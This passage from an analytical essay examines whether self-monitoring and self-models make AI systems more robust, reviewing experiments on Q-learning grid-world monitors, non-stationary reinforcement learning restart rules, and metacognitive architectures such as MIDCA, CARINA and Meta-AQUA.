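The program used Q-learning, a standard way for a program to learn from rewards which actions to take. It keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation. The number estimates how much reward the action will eventually bring, with later rewards counting for less. After every move the program adjusts the number it has just relied on. With the settings that Anderson and colleagues chose, the rule was

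new Q = old Q + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best Q in the next square − old Q)

The program took the action with the highest Q-value, except on 5% of turns, when it moved at random to keep exploring.

The world was an eight-by-eight grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After reaching a reward, the program restarted from a random empty square. It had 10,000 turns to learn a good policy. Then the researchers switched the values of the rewards without warning and let it run for another 10,000 turns. They tried 22 switches, with 20 runs of each. They scored performance as the average reward per turn divided by the average an ideal learner would earn in the same world.

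A standard Q-learner never stops learning, so it adapts in the end. To see how its difficulties grew with the size of a change, Anderson and colleagues devised a scale:

Size = T/16 + 3P + N

T is the number of squares in which the best direction of travel changes, P counts penalties that became rewards, and N counts rewards that became penalties. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 changes no directions and has size 0. Swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10 changes the direction in all 64 squares, so its size is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

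Changes of sign count extra because the program's learned behaviour makes them harder to detect. Suppose that stepping into a corner had a Q-value of 10 and the corner now gives a reward of −10. Leaving later rewards aside, the first visit lowers the value to 0 and the second to −5. But squares further away still have the high values they inherited from the old reward, so the program keeps returning to the area. It also avoids the other corner, where the penalty has become a reward. Even from an adjacent square, it enters that corner only if it makes a random move in the right direction, which has a 1.25% chance of happening each turn.

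The standard learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between size and later performance.

### Five monitors

The simplest monitor compared each reward with the expected one. After three unexpected rewards in a row, it discarded the whole policy, and the program started learning from scratch.

The "sensitive" monitor also counted an anomaly when the gap between rewards was three times as long as expected or when average reward fell to 85% of the expected level. After three anomalies of any kind, it discarded the policy. Two other versions used the same detector but kept the policy and made more random moves. One raised the share of random moves to 80% for 2,000 turns, and the other raised it to 80% and then lowered it steadily back to 5% over the same period.

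The last monitor graded each anomaly before responding. A penalty that had become a reward scored 4 points, as did an above-average reward that had become a penalty. A long gap or a low average scored 2, and most minor surprises scored 1. If three anomalies added up to more than 7 points, the monitor discarded the policy. Otherwise it raised the share of random moves by 10 percentage points for each point scored, and the increase faded over 2,000 turns.

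| Learner | Average over all 10,000 turns after the switch | Average over the last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple monitor | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive monitor | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive detector, steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive detector, fading exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Graded response | 0.567 | Not reported |

The graded monitor did best overall, about 7% better than no monitor. Both exploring versions did worse than no monitor, although they used the same detector as the sensitive version. So detecting a change helped only when the response suited the change.

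### What the averages hide

The simple monitor improved average performance by only about 3%, but its effect varied greatly between switches. The ratio of its performance to the standard learner's correlated at 0.79 with the size of the change. After a large change, the old policy led the standard learner towards a penalty, and starting again was much faster than correcting the table entry by entry. After a small change, the old policy was still nearly right, and the monitored learner spent time relearning what it had discarded.

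As an invented example, if a monitor improved performance by 40% after four switches and reduced it by 5% after the other 18, the mean gain would be only about 3%. A designer who expects rare but drastic changes should care more about the 40% gain than the mean.

The graded monitor was meant to keep the gains and avoid the losses. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2006 that it did at least as well as the standard learner in all cases, but in their 2007 summary they mentioned "some under-performance in response to mid-range perturbations". The graded monitor also did worse than the sensitive monitor after some of the largest changes. A program that avoids part of its world has little evidence about what has changed there, so the graded monitor could mistake a serious change for a minor one and respond too mildly.

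The methods rank differently over the last 2,000 turns because exploration lowers reward at first and raises it later. A program that makes random moves on 80% of its turns earns little, but it learns the new world more thoroughly. The steady explorer had the worst average over the whole period and the best reported average at the end. After 10,000 turns, its total reward trailed the standard learner's by the equivalent of 200 turns of ideal reward. If both had kept their late rates, it would have caught up in another 2,000 turns. Its ranking therefore depends on when the experiment stops, or on how soon the world changes again.

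### When a false alarm costs more than a repair

The group's condition for monitoring to help, D × V > F × I, is that responding to real changes improves performance more than responding to false alarms reduces it. V and I are each the area between two performance curves, one with the response and one without it, so they depend on how the monitor responds as well as on the world. For example, discarding a policy after a false alarm reduces performance more than exploring for a while does.

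These invented figures show how the better response to an alarm can depend on how often the world changes. Over a long run, a monitor raises five false alarms in either of two worlds. It also detects eight real changes in the world that changes often, but only two in the one that rarely changes. Discarding the policy gains 300 units of performance after a real change and loses 200 after a false alarm. Exploring gains 150 and loses 50.

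| Response | Busy world: eight real changes | Quiet world: two real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the policy | 2,400 − 1,000 = **1,400 gained** | 600 − 1,000 = **400 lost** |
| Explore for a while | 1,200 − 250 = **950 gained** | 300 − 250 = **50 gained** |

With the same detector, the monitor that discards policies is the better choice in the world that changes often and worse than no monitor in the world that rarely changes. A designer who knows the detector's accuracy but not how often the world will change therefore can't tell whether to install the monitor.

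The grid experiments favoured monitoring because every run contained a real change and the rewards were fixed numbers, so an unexpected reward always meant that something had changed. Anderson and colleagues saw no reason in principle why their methods should fail with variable rewards, but they did not test this. Even in the grid, the average reward and the time between rewards varied by chance. The sensitive monitor sometimes overreacted to this variation, and some learners went through three or four policies in a single run.

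### Is this self-knowledge?

All five monitors track the size of rewards, and most versions also track their frequency and average. None examines how the program chose a move or which Q-values the change has made wrong. A definition of metacognition that requires a representation of the system's reasoning would exclude them all.

Some of them would meet a looser definition, such as that of Nolte and colleagues, which requires a self-model but allows statistics of a system's behaviour to count as one. A record of the program's usual reward per turn is a self-model by that standard and by the definition used here. The reward expected in a particular corner is harder to count as one, because it is a prediction about the grid.

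The simple monitor checked only predictions about rewards in the grid. The sensitive monitor also checked two statistics about the program's own performance, but responded in the same way. The average rose from 0.545 to 0.546, too little to count as an improvement when the published averages come with no measure of variation. The extra statistics sped up the reaction to large changes, but they also caused needless restarts that largely cancelled the benefit.

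The graded monitor's further gain, from 0.546 to 0.567, is better evidence for the "assess" step of the metacognitive loop. But the graded monitor also waited 2,000 turns after each response before responding again, and ignored some kinds of anomaly if they recurred within 50 turns. Since the sensitive monitor's main fault was overreaction, the waiting period alone might explain much of the improvement. The experiment needed a version that waited but did not grade.

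A monitor with a model of the program's reasoning could trace which Q-values depended on the changed reward and clear only those, so the program would keep the rest of what it had learned. None of these monitors did this. Anderson and colleagues mention clearing selected parts of a policy as a possible improvement but did not test it.

### Ordinary change detection

The experiments compared monitored learners with each other and with an unmonitored one, but not with a learner that used a standard statistical test for change, even though such a test could have triggered the same restart. Anderson and colleagues discussed a learner with a "change detector" that recalled old policies when a familiar environment returned. They considered it similar in spirit to their own work but thought a system should monitor its performance as well as its environment. We cannot tell from their results whether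 monitoring both is better.

One common test looks for a point at which the average of a series of results seems to have shifted. For results between 0 and 1, a simplified version calculates

Evidence = 2k(A − M)² + 2(n − k)(B − M)²

Here the first k of n results average A, the rest average B, and all n average M. The test tries every possible k. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a test of this kind that raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds ln(n^1.5/δ), where δ sets the tolerated chance of a false alarm.

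Suppose that 20 results averaged 0.9 and later ones average 0.1, with δ at 5% (these numbers are invented). After five low results, the evidence is 5.1 and the threshold is 7.8, so there is no alarm. After ten, the evidence is 8.5 and the threshold is 8.1, so the test raises an alarm. A rule that raises an alarm after three surprises would react sooner, but it has no comparable way to set the chance of a false alarm when results vary. The test needs no information about how the learner works.

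Learning programs that detect change already existed when the Maryland group published its results. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) describes one from *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006). That program kept several partial models of its world, tracked how well each predicted events, and switched models or built a new one when it detected a change. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also combines change detection with specialised models for different situations. Unlike the grid-world monitors, such a program can return to what it learned earlier instead of starting from nothing.

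### Monitoring the learner or monitoring the world

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), by Wei and Luo, presents MASTER, which can wrap around many different learners. It restarts a learner when the rewards depart too far from what the theory of that learner would allow in a stable world. Like the metacognitive loop, MASTER compares a system's performance with its expected performance.

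MASTER has strong theoretical guarantees, but its two tests for change almost never trigger a restart. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before either test can do so. With the settings proposed for the simplest case, a repeated choice between two options, the minimum is 143 billion. In shorter runs MASTER behaves much like a learner that restarts at random, and in simulations ordinary change detection consistently did better. In 2026 the same team reported an error in the proof behind MASTER's guarantees.

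Gerogiannis and colleagues' own method, DARLING, tests for changes in the world directly. It records the rewards and situations that follow each action, and restarts the learner when it detects a shift in either. They tested it in ten simulated environments over 50,000 episodes, with an average of 659 changes in the hardest setting. DARLING earned more reward than MASTER and the other methods in every scenario.

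These results are only moderate evidence against the idea that a system should monitor its own performance first. MASTER failed because its thresholds were far too cautious, and a performance monitor with better thresholds might have done well. The tests of DARLING also come from its inventors.

Nonaka and colleagues show that a performance monitor can work. Their program records how much reward it earned while learning (L), the most it has earned since (B) and what it earns now (C), all over periods of equal length. With m periods left, it restarts if

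C × m < L + B × (m − 1)

The left side estimates the total reward from carrying on. The right side assumes one period of relearning followed by a return to the best performance. If L is 20, B is 100 and C is 60, restarting is better with three periods left, by 220 to 180, but with two left both choices yield 120. This rule addresses the problem seen in the last 2,000 turns of the grid experiments, because it weighs the reward lost during relearning against the time left to benefit from it.

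The experiments compared the new rule with a learner that restarted on a fixed schedule. Combined with partial restarts, which kept some of what the program had learned, the rule reduced the reward lost relative to ideal play by 45% in one environment and 74% in another. But a fixed schedule is a weak baseline, and the partial restarts relied on advance information about how much the environment could change. Nonaka and colleagues present this as a better restart rule and don't invoke metacognition, though their three numbers are as much a self-model as anything in the grid experiments.

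Their method also needs only a few running totals, which illustrates the Maryland group's argument that a system is easier to monitor than its world. DARLING, by contrast, would keep 5,120 records of rewards and 327,680 of transitions between squares in an eight-by-eight grid with four actions and episodes of 20 steps. A computer can handle that many, but a much larger world would require too many unless the designer could exploit some structure in it.

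### Changes that leave no trace

Both kinds of monitor can miss a change in something the system rarely does. In the grid, the missed change was the penalty that had become a reward. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, point out that good learners are especially prone to this problem because they quickly settle on the best actions and rarely try the others. Their method makes the learner try a selected set of actions at intervals, checks the results for change, and restarts the learner when it detects one. It outperformed competing methods in nine kinds of repeated-choice problem. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had suggested a similar search that would send the program to places its policy avoided.

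Waiting for poor results cannot reveal some faults. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened motor that its current task never uses. The robot observes exactly what it would if the motor were healthy, so passive monitoring cannot detect the fault, even though a later task may depend on that motor.

Their method tests the motors before that happens, using a model of the robot's own parts. The robot sends a short test command to one motor and compares the response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known loss of strength. For example, if the second prediction is for a motor at half strength and the response falls midway between the two, the motor has about three quarters of its strength left. The robot can then correct its commands or decline a task that it probably cannot do. Here the self-model supplies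 information that an alarm on poor results could not. However, the method assumes that at most one part has changed and that the designers have modelled how each part behaves when it weakens.

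## Does the gain come from the self-model or from the learning it triggers? MIDCA and other comparisons

When a grid-world monitor discarded a policy, it made the program start learning again but had no part in what the program then learned. MIDCA, a cognitive architecture that Michael Cox and others have worked on since about 2011, does more with its self-model. It records its own reasoning, searches the record for the cause of a failure, and sets itself a specific learning goal. The design combines the metacognitive loop with ideas from Meta-AQUA, Cox's earlier program for understanding stories.

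In a 2021 test, a MIDCA agent clearly outperformed an agent that had no self-model and could not learn, so we can't tell from this result whether the gain came from the self-model or the learning.

### Two cycles and a model of thinking

*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes MIDCA, the "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture". Its lower cycle deals with the world in six phases: the program perceives its surroundings, interprets them, evaluates whether it has reached its goals, commits to new goals, makes a plan and carries out the next step. The upper cycle has the same six phases, but it perceives a record of the lower cycle and acts by changing the lower cycle.

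The program runs the whole upper cycle after every phase of the lower cycle, so one pass through the lower cycle includes six rounds of self-examination. Cox and colleagues accept that a system under severe time pressure might do better to use that computing for its task.

The upper cycle works from an explicit self-model with three parts:

Self-model = (mental states, mental actions, transition function)

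A mental state is a list of seven items: the current goal, the agenda of goals still to achieve, the current plan, the program's picture of the world, any discrepancies it has detected, any explanations it has produced, and the last action it took. There are eight mental actions, which are perceiving, detecting discrepancies, explaining, adding a goal, evaluating, committing to a goal, planning and acting. The transition function gives the mental state that should follow when the program performs a particular mental action in a particular state. The reasoning trace is then a sequence of alternating states and actions:

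state 0, action 1, state 1, action 2, state 2, …

The upper cycle compares this trace with expectations of the form (before, mental action, after). Two examples are (a goal, planning, a plan) and (a discrepancy, explaining, an explanation). If the program had a goal before planning but has no plan afterwards, its planning has failed.

These expectations apply to any task because they refer only to the program's own reasoning. But they check only whether a plan or an explanation exists, so even a disastrous plan passes. Soar has a similar weakness, since a wrong rule causes no impasse if no other rule conflicts with it.

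When an expectation fails, the upper cycle can set one of three kinds of goal. It can switch the lower cycle to another method of reasoning, for example adapting an old plan instead of searching for a new one. It can change the lower cycle's goals, for example to an easier goal that serves the same purpose when resources are short. Or it can have the program learn something.

### A gardener with a faulty model of spraying

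Cox and colleagues illustrate the learning goal with a gardening agent that has to remove invasive plants with herbicide and keep native plants alive. It does not know that the herbicide also kills everything in the neighbouring squares. In one example, invasive plants grow at squares (3,2) and (2,5), and a native plant grows at (3,3).

1. *Act.* The agent moves to (3,2) and sprays. The invasive plant dies, and so does the native plant next to it.
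2. *Notice.* The lower cycle expected the native plant to survive, so it records a discrepancy.
3. *Fail to explain.* Nothing in the agent's model of spraying accounts for the death, so it produces no explanation.
4. *Diagnose.* The upper cycle finds a discrepancy before the attempt to explain and no explanation after it. It searches a library of stored explanation patterns for one that fits. The matching pattern says that this happens when the agent has sprayed, no other agent is nearby, and its knowledge of spraying is incomplete.
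5. *Set a goal.* The upper cycle adopts the goal of learning a better model of spraying.
6. *Learn.* A standard planning program produces a plan with one step, "perform learning". This step runs FOIL, a general method from 1990 for learning logical rules from examples. If the dead plant stood north of the target, FOIL might learn that spraying a square also sprays the square to its north a moment later.
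7. *Correct the model.* The agent adds this effect to its description of spraying and uses it in later plans.

The agent corrects its model gradually, so it may have to kill more native plants before it learns about the other directions.

Much of this process does not depend on the self-model. The lower cycle detected the dead plant by itself, and FOIL can learn rules without any record of a program's reasoning. The upper cycle linked detection to learning by treating the missing explanation as a fault and attributing it to the model of spraying. Even this diagnosis came from a stored pattern that already included incomplete knowledge of spraying as a cause.

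That link could still be valuable, because a surprise doesn't always mean that the agent's knowledge is wrong. Cox and colleagues point out that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it could have explained the death and set a goal of stopping that gardener. It would have had no reason to change its model of spraying. A simpler program that revised its model after every surprise might have learned something false. But the same mechanism can also prevent learning. If the other gardener's spraying was harmless, the agent's explanation would be wrong, and the upper cycle would not detect a problem because an explanation was present.

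### The garden experiments

The 2021 tests used a 10-by-10 grid with a walkway around a central garden. Plants grew at random positions in the garden, no more than one to a square. Cox and colleagues gave the agents problems with between 1 and 20 goals and ran 100 random trials for each number of goals, or 2,000 trials in all. In the first experiment, 75% of the plants were native and 25% invasive. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 60% native and 40% invasive plants.

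The MIDCA agent learned from its mistakes and could then reject goals that it predicted would do harm. A standard planning agent did neither, and carried out its plan to remove every invasive plant regardless of what grew next to them.

The MIDCA agent did significantly better than the standard agent in the first experiment. On problems with 20 goals, it achieved a much higher median number of goals, and its results varied much less. Its advantage was smaller in the second experiment, which Cox and colleagues attribute to a mix of plants in which native and invasive plants stood next to each other less often. They graph the scores without stating the averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with results from other systems.

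Both agents achieved a smaller share of their goals as the problems grew. Some goals were impossible even with a perfect model of spraying, because the agent could not always kill an invasive plant without also killing a native one. The MIDCA agent had learned a complete model by the time it reached the 20-goal problems. Its curve therefore reflects both the growing difficulty of the problems and the agent's growing experience.

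The scoring favors agents that avoid spraying. If each plant counts as one goal, as in the worked example, a 20-goal problem in the first experiment has 15 native plants and 5 invasive ones. An agent that never sprayed would keep all the native plants and achieve 75% of its goals without learning anything. In the second experiment it would achieve 60%.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that each of the 5 invasive plants has two native neighbours of its own. Suppose also that a well-informed agent can kill two of the invasive plants safely by spraying from a different square. These figures are invented:

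| Agent | Invasive plants removed | Native plants alive | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays every invasive plant | 5 | 5 | 10 of 20 |
| Never sprays | 0 | 15 | 15 of 20 |
| Sprays only where it is safe | 2 | 15 | 17 of 20 |

In this case, the well-informed agent achieves seven more goals than the agent that always sprays, but five of the seven come from not spraying. This might also partly explain why the real advantage shrank in the second experiment, where there were fewer native plants to protect by doing nothing.

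### The missing agents

The MIDCA agent differed from its rival in three ways. It learned, it could reject goals, and it had a self-model. Separating these would take at least two more agents:

| Agent | Learns | Can reject goals | Has a self-model | In the 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cautious planner | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary learner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
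| MIDCA agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most important comparison is with the ordinary learner. It could run FOIL whenever an action had an effect that its model had not predicted, and it could reject harmful goals in the same way as the MIDCA agent.

MIDCA's advantage over such a learner might be small in the garden as described. Only one agent was gardening, and its faulty model of spraying caused the unexpected deaths, so the upper cycle seems to have had few misleading surprises to filter out. Diagnosis would matter more in a garden where careless neighbours, frost and disease could also kill plants.

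Cox and colleagues recognise that they did not make this comparison, which they call "problematic from our point of view". They regard deliberate learning as metacognitive in itself, because an agent has to consider why its reasoning failed and then decide what to learn. On this view, an agent that learns deliberately without metacognition is a contradiction, so an experimenter cannot build one. They acknowledge that the standard account of learning is different, even among cognitive architecture researchers, and leave the matter to future work.

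This argument has some merit. Any rival approach needs a rule for when to learn and what to learn about. An agent that follows the rule "run FOIL when an action has an unexpected effect" is already monitoring its own predictions, so a determined defender of self-models could call the rule a very small self-model.

But the definition affects only what we call the rival, not how well it would do. The rival rule uses no trace of mental states, no library of explanation patterns and no learning goals, which are the parts of MIDCA whose value is in question. If the simple rule did just as well in the garden, a designer could leave them out. Cox and colleagues also allow that simpler forms of learning, such as learning from rewards, may operate at lower levels of cognition, so they do not regard all learning as metacognitive. Researchers have built similar rivals before. For example, Etzioni designed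 STATIC to match PRODIGY's learning without a record of past reasoning.

An experimenter could also run the test by disabling part of MIDCA. Nolte and colleagues describe versions that look for anomalies in two ways. One method compares current observations with a machine-learned statistical model of what is normal. The other examines the reasoning trace, which takes much more computing, so MIDCA uses it only after the statistical method has raised an alarm. The experimenter could switch off the examination of the trace but keep the alarm and the learning method.

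### Earlier tests of MIDCA

Cox and colleagues cite their earlier publications as evidence that the benefits extend to other tasks. They also say those publications covered only parts of the upper cycle, such as detecting failed expectations, and made large assumptions about the rest. The 2021 gardener was the first agent to use the complete cycle.

The 2016 paper *MIDCA* presents the architecture as a way for agents to act robustly and manage unexpected events. Its experiment tested how the program generates new goals when something surprising happens. Nolte and colleagues list it among evaluations that did not specifically test the use of a reasoning trace, so the experiment is at most indirect evidence that the self-model helps. They count a 2018 study by Dannenhauer, Cox and Muñoz-Avila as a proper comparison in which the complete system performed better, but they give no figures for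 it.

Their review lists the 2021 garden test twice, once among the comparisons of a system with and without its metacognition, and again among the evaluations that were not specific to metacognition. This is understandable, because the standard planner lacked much else besides the self-model.

### Six comparisons among 35 architectures

MIDCA is one of the better-tested systems of its kind. In a 2025 review, Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases, screened more than 5,000 records and found 101 relevant reports on 35 architectures. To qualify, an architecture had to keep a memory of its own internal processing and use it to improve how it worked. Only six of the 35 architectures, about 17%, had a quantitative ablation test of this ability.

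| System | What the added component does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIDCA | Diagnoses failed reasoning and starts learning | Better |
| CARINA | Monitors memory searches and changes the search method | Better: 98% against 71% |
| BICA | Guides imagined steps towards a goal | Better |
| Case-based reasoner (Arcos, Mülâyim and Leake) | Examines its own reasoning, using a classification of failures | Better |
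| Meta-AQUA | Diagnoses failed explanations of stories | Better |
| ACT-R | Remembers which strategies have worked | Usually worse, but better on altered problems |

The table shows five successes out of six, but it combines components that have little in common. The system that Arcos and colleagues built, for example, used introspection to improve case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. BICA, a family of architectures modelled on human mental states, represents itself as several "I"s. One of them controls another that imagines possible movements, and it favours imagined steps that come closer to the goal. A conventional planner can use the same preference without representing itself, so BICA's improvement may come more from a good search rule than from self-knowledge.

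Nolte and colleagues found no quantitative comparisons among the 35 architectures and conclude that they cannot say which approaches work best or deserve more research. They also describe the tasks as close to toy problems: simulated games, analogy puzzles, simple sums and short stories. The only real-world experiment they found used a robot that played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe.

Many of the other evaluations measured other things. The reading program ISAAC answered comprehension questions about short science fiction stories, and teachers grading blind rated its answers as comparable to those of human readers or better. CLARION's developers examined whether it made the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as being too confident in wrong answers. Copying human overconfidence is a success for a psychological model but would be a fault in a system that had to be robust.

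The results would be hard to check independently. Most of the teams have not released their code, and only about 40% of the architectures have a published schema or other precise description of how they represent their own reasoning.

The review probably misses some relevant tests, because it covers only systems whose designers presented them as cognitive architectures. It also left out a version of the metacognitive loop that recorded the system's actions but not its internal processing. Minton's measurements of PRODIGY with and without learned rules are not among the six, although PRODIGY is one of the 35 architectures. The true share of systems with a good test may be somewhat higher than 17%, but these additions would not change the result much.

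### A tutor with broken links

The clearest published figures come from FUNPRO, a program that tutors engineering students in introductory programming. In *Metamemory for Information Retrieval from Long-term Memory in Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Caro, Josyula and Jiménez (2013) describe adding a component that monitors the program's searches of its own memory. Nolte and colleagues treat this work as part of CARINA, a metacognitive architecture.

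FUNPRO chooses learning materials to suit each student's learning style. Sometimes it selects an item and then finds that the link to it is broken, so it needs a search that excludes that item. The added component keeps a history of searches, with the requirements of each, the method used and the result. When the requirements change, it goes through three checks:

1. If a method worked well on a similar search in the past, it recommends that method.
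2. If there is no such method, it checks whether the program has any knowledge that would help to meet the new requirements. If so, it recommends a method that can use this knowledge.
3. If neither check succeeds, it recommends stopping the search.

The experimenters created 50 simulated students and 400 learning items, 20 for each of 20 teaching tactics. They ran eight sessions, repeating each five times. They made 40 items unavailable in the first session and 40 more in each later session, so only 80 were still available in the last.

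Without the component, an average of 71% of the recommended items were available, and the figure fell as more links broke. With the component, the average was 98%, and it was still 94% in the final session.

This is a better-designed test of robustness than most. It compares the same tutor with and without the component, increases the damage in regular steps, and directly measures how well the tutor copes. Its weakness is that the version without the component apparently had no way to exclude a broken item and search again. A programmer could add that ability with a short loop that tries the next suitable item until one works.

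A rough calculation suggests how well such a loop might do. In the last session, 80% of the items were unavailable. If the faults fell at random and any of the 20 items for a tactic would do, the chance that all 20 were unavailable would be

0.8^20 ≈ 0.01

The loop would therefore find a working item about 99% of the time. If only 12 of the items suited the student, the loop would still succeed about 93% of the time, close to the 94% the tutor achieved with self-monitoring. The component's history of searches may have added little beyond the benefit of trying again.

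A history of searches would be more useful if different problems needed different methods. FUNPRO was also designed to change its search after a student rated an item badly or did poorly in a lesson, where the right response is less obvious. But the published figures cover only ordinary first searches and broken links.

CARINA later gained a second monitoring cycle, so that one monitors its reasoning and the other its memory. In *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues present this as an improvement on a single cycle. They tried it in an agent that matched students' descriptions of local problems to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The agent processed answers from 15 students in about 0.36 seconds each on average, and its monitoring output included an answer it had failed to match. This shows that the two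 cycles can run together, but showing that two are better than one would require comparing the agent's accuracy with one cycle and with two.

### When a record of past success gets in the way

ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thinking, is the exception among the six. According to Nolte and colleagues, the tested version records which strategy it used each time and how well it worked, then combines the records for each strategy into a single average. Keeping these records generally made performance worse on the problem-solving task, but improved it when the experimenters randomised the problems or made them smaller.

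The review doesn't explain this pattern, but small samples could produce it. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves 60%. After three attempts with each, the worse strategy will have the better record about 15% of the time. A program that chooses by its record will then switch to the worse strategy, while a program that always uses the better one avoids the mistake. If a change in the problems cuts the first strategy's success rate to 20%, the record will soon show this, but the program without a record will keep using that strategy and usually fail.

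Similarly, in the grid-world tests, restarting helped after large changes and hurt after small ones. For a study of robustness, the altered problems in the ACT-R test matter more than the original ones, and without them the record would seem useless. The original problems are still needed to show the harm the record does in normal conditions.

However, the figures behind this result need checking, because the review cites Reitter and Lebiere (2012), in *Social Cognition*, whose abstract describes a different experiment. Groups of agents play a foraging game in which they have to share information, and they gradually forget what they have stored. Some groups also filter the information that passes between them. These groups did best when they forgot at about the rate people typically do, while agents that did not filter benefited from forgetting faster. Like Kennedy and De Jong's work on Soar,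 this suggests that discarding old information can help a system in a changing environment, but it does not test whether keeping a record of past strategies helps.

### Which results reach print

The people who developed these systems also chose the tasks, built the simpler versions for comparison and decided what to publish. Each of these choices can favour the self-model without any dishonesty. A team that has spent years on a metacognitive architecture has little reason to spend months improving the simpler version. If the first test shows no benefit, the team may reasonably assume the program has a bug, fix something and test again.

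Selective publication alone could produce a record like the one in the review. Suppose ten teams test their systems, and the self-model helps in five cases and hurts in the other five. If all five successes are published but only one of the failures is, the published record will show five successes out of six. The same record could arise if self-models usually help. We cannot tell from six published results which explanation is right, particularly when the other 29 architectures have no such test.

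Nolte and colleagues could not carry out the bias assessment usual in systematic reviews. They explain that reviewers cannot look for faults such as a lack of randomisation when the evaluations are missing. In medicine, researchers often register a trial before it begins, so that others can see if the results never appear. Teams could easily do something similar here by publishing their tasks, comparison systems and measure of success before running the programs.

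The ACT-R result is some evidence against severe bias, since its authors could have reported only the altered problems.

### Systems that cannot run without their meta-level

Tests may also be scarce because some systems cannot run with their metacognition switched off. Soar cannot run without its impasses, and Nolte and colleagues point out that other systems have the same problem.

Their example is SCADS, a 1998 program that models how children discover better ways to add. In 5% of its runs, SCADS rearranges the steps of one of its methods. It keeps a new arrangement if it is consistently more efficient. SCADS also examines traces of its earlier runs to find and remove redundant steps. Without its meta-level, it could still add but could no longer learn, which is its purpose. Its developers tested whether it discovered the same methods as children, rather than how it performed without the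 meta-level, and it matched children in several respects.

One solution is to judge SCADS by a different purpose, adding quickly. An experimenter could then compare its basic adding methods with the complete program. The published results don't allow this, because they cover only the complete program before and after learning. Even before learning, the complete program sometimes tries rearranged methods, and many of these are probably slow or wrong. The basic methods alone might therefore do better than the complete program at the start, in which case using its early results as the baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the meta-level.

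The objection is valid for experiments that remove a meta-level, but an experimenter can instead replace it with something simpler. For example, a simplified SCADS could keep the random rearrangements and the tally of how long each method takes, but not the ability to inspect individual steps. This version would still learn, so comparing it with the full SCADS would measure what the inspection adds.

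An experimenter could also leave the whole meta-level running but give MIDCA's upper cycle a trace from a different trial. The versions with the right and wrong traces would have the same ability to learn. If the agent recovered just as well with the wrong trace, the content of its self-model would not be contributing to its recovery. If it did worse, the reason might be that a false record does more harm than no record. Ruling that out would take a third version with a simple trigger for learning and no trace.

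## Do self-models help with failures their designers did not foresee?

Giving MIDCA the wrong trace would show only whether its self-model helps it recover from the failures in the test, whereas brittleness concerns failures nobody prepared for. A system can diagnose a failure only if its self-model has terms to describe that failure, and designers usually supply those terms. MIDCA could attribute a failure to its model of spraying because a stored explanation pattern already included incomplete knowledge as a cause. Remote Agent could not diagnose its own deadlock because its self-model described the hardware but not the signals between its tasks.

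A sceptic can therefore argue that self-models still depend on a list of foreseen problems. The designer lists what can go wrong in reasoning, such as missing facts and bad rules, instead of what can go wrong in the world, such as fences and mud. Defenders reply that the list of reasoning faults is much shorter and that each entry covers a great many events, so a designer could prepare for a failure without having imagined it.

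### Meta-AQUA and the barking dog

Meta-AQUA is the most detailed attempt to put that reply into practice. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, describe how the program takes in a story event by event and tries to explain anything odd. It recognises five kinds of failure by comparing what it expected with what happened:

| | It had an expectation | It had none |
|---|---|---|
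| Something happened | Contradiction, or unexpected success | Impasse (it tried to explain and could not), or surprise (it should have tried) |
| Nothing happened | False expectation | Nothing to learn from |

Cox and Ram also list sixteen possible causes of failure. Reasoning depends on knowledge, goals, methods and input. Each of these can be missing or wrong, and the program can also fail to select the right one from those it has.

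As it works through a story, Meta-AQUA stores a trace of what prompted each decision, why it chose as it did and what resulted. It also has a library of patterns that link a type of failure to a likely cause and to goals for learning. One of the stories shows how these work together:

1. A police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA knows that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, but it has no knowledge of police dogs.
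2. It guesses that the vase threatened the dog.
3. The story later gives the real reason, which is that the dog had detected marijuana.
4. Meta-AQUA retrieves a pattern for new situations, in which a program applies an old explanation because it lacks the right one.
5. The pattern supplies two learning goals. The program has to reconcile its definition of barking with the new case, and it has to learn when each explanation applies.
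6. A planning program arranges the learning methods in order. Meta-AQUA broadens its definition of barking, generalises the new explanation, stores it, and adjusts the cues for recalling both explanations so that it won't confuse them.

The program has to change the definition before it sets the cues, because cues set first would refer to the old definition. After learning from this story, Meta-AQUA read another in which a dog barked at a refrigerator, and it predicted contraband before the story mentioned any.

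The pattern is not specific to dogs. It applies equally well to a story in which a woman hits a ball and the program, whose only explanation for hitting is that people hit things to hurt them, infers that she wants to hurt the ball. This supports the defenders' claim that one description of a reasoning fault can cover unrelated events. However, the stories gave Meta-AQUA the correct explanations, which a robot would rarely get.

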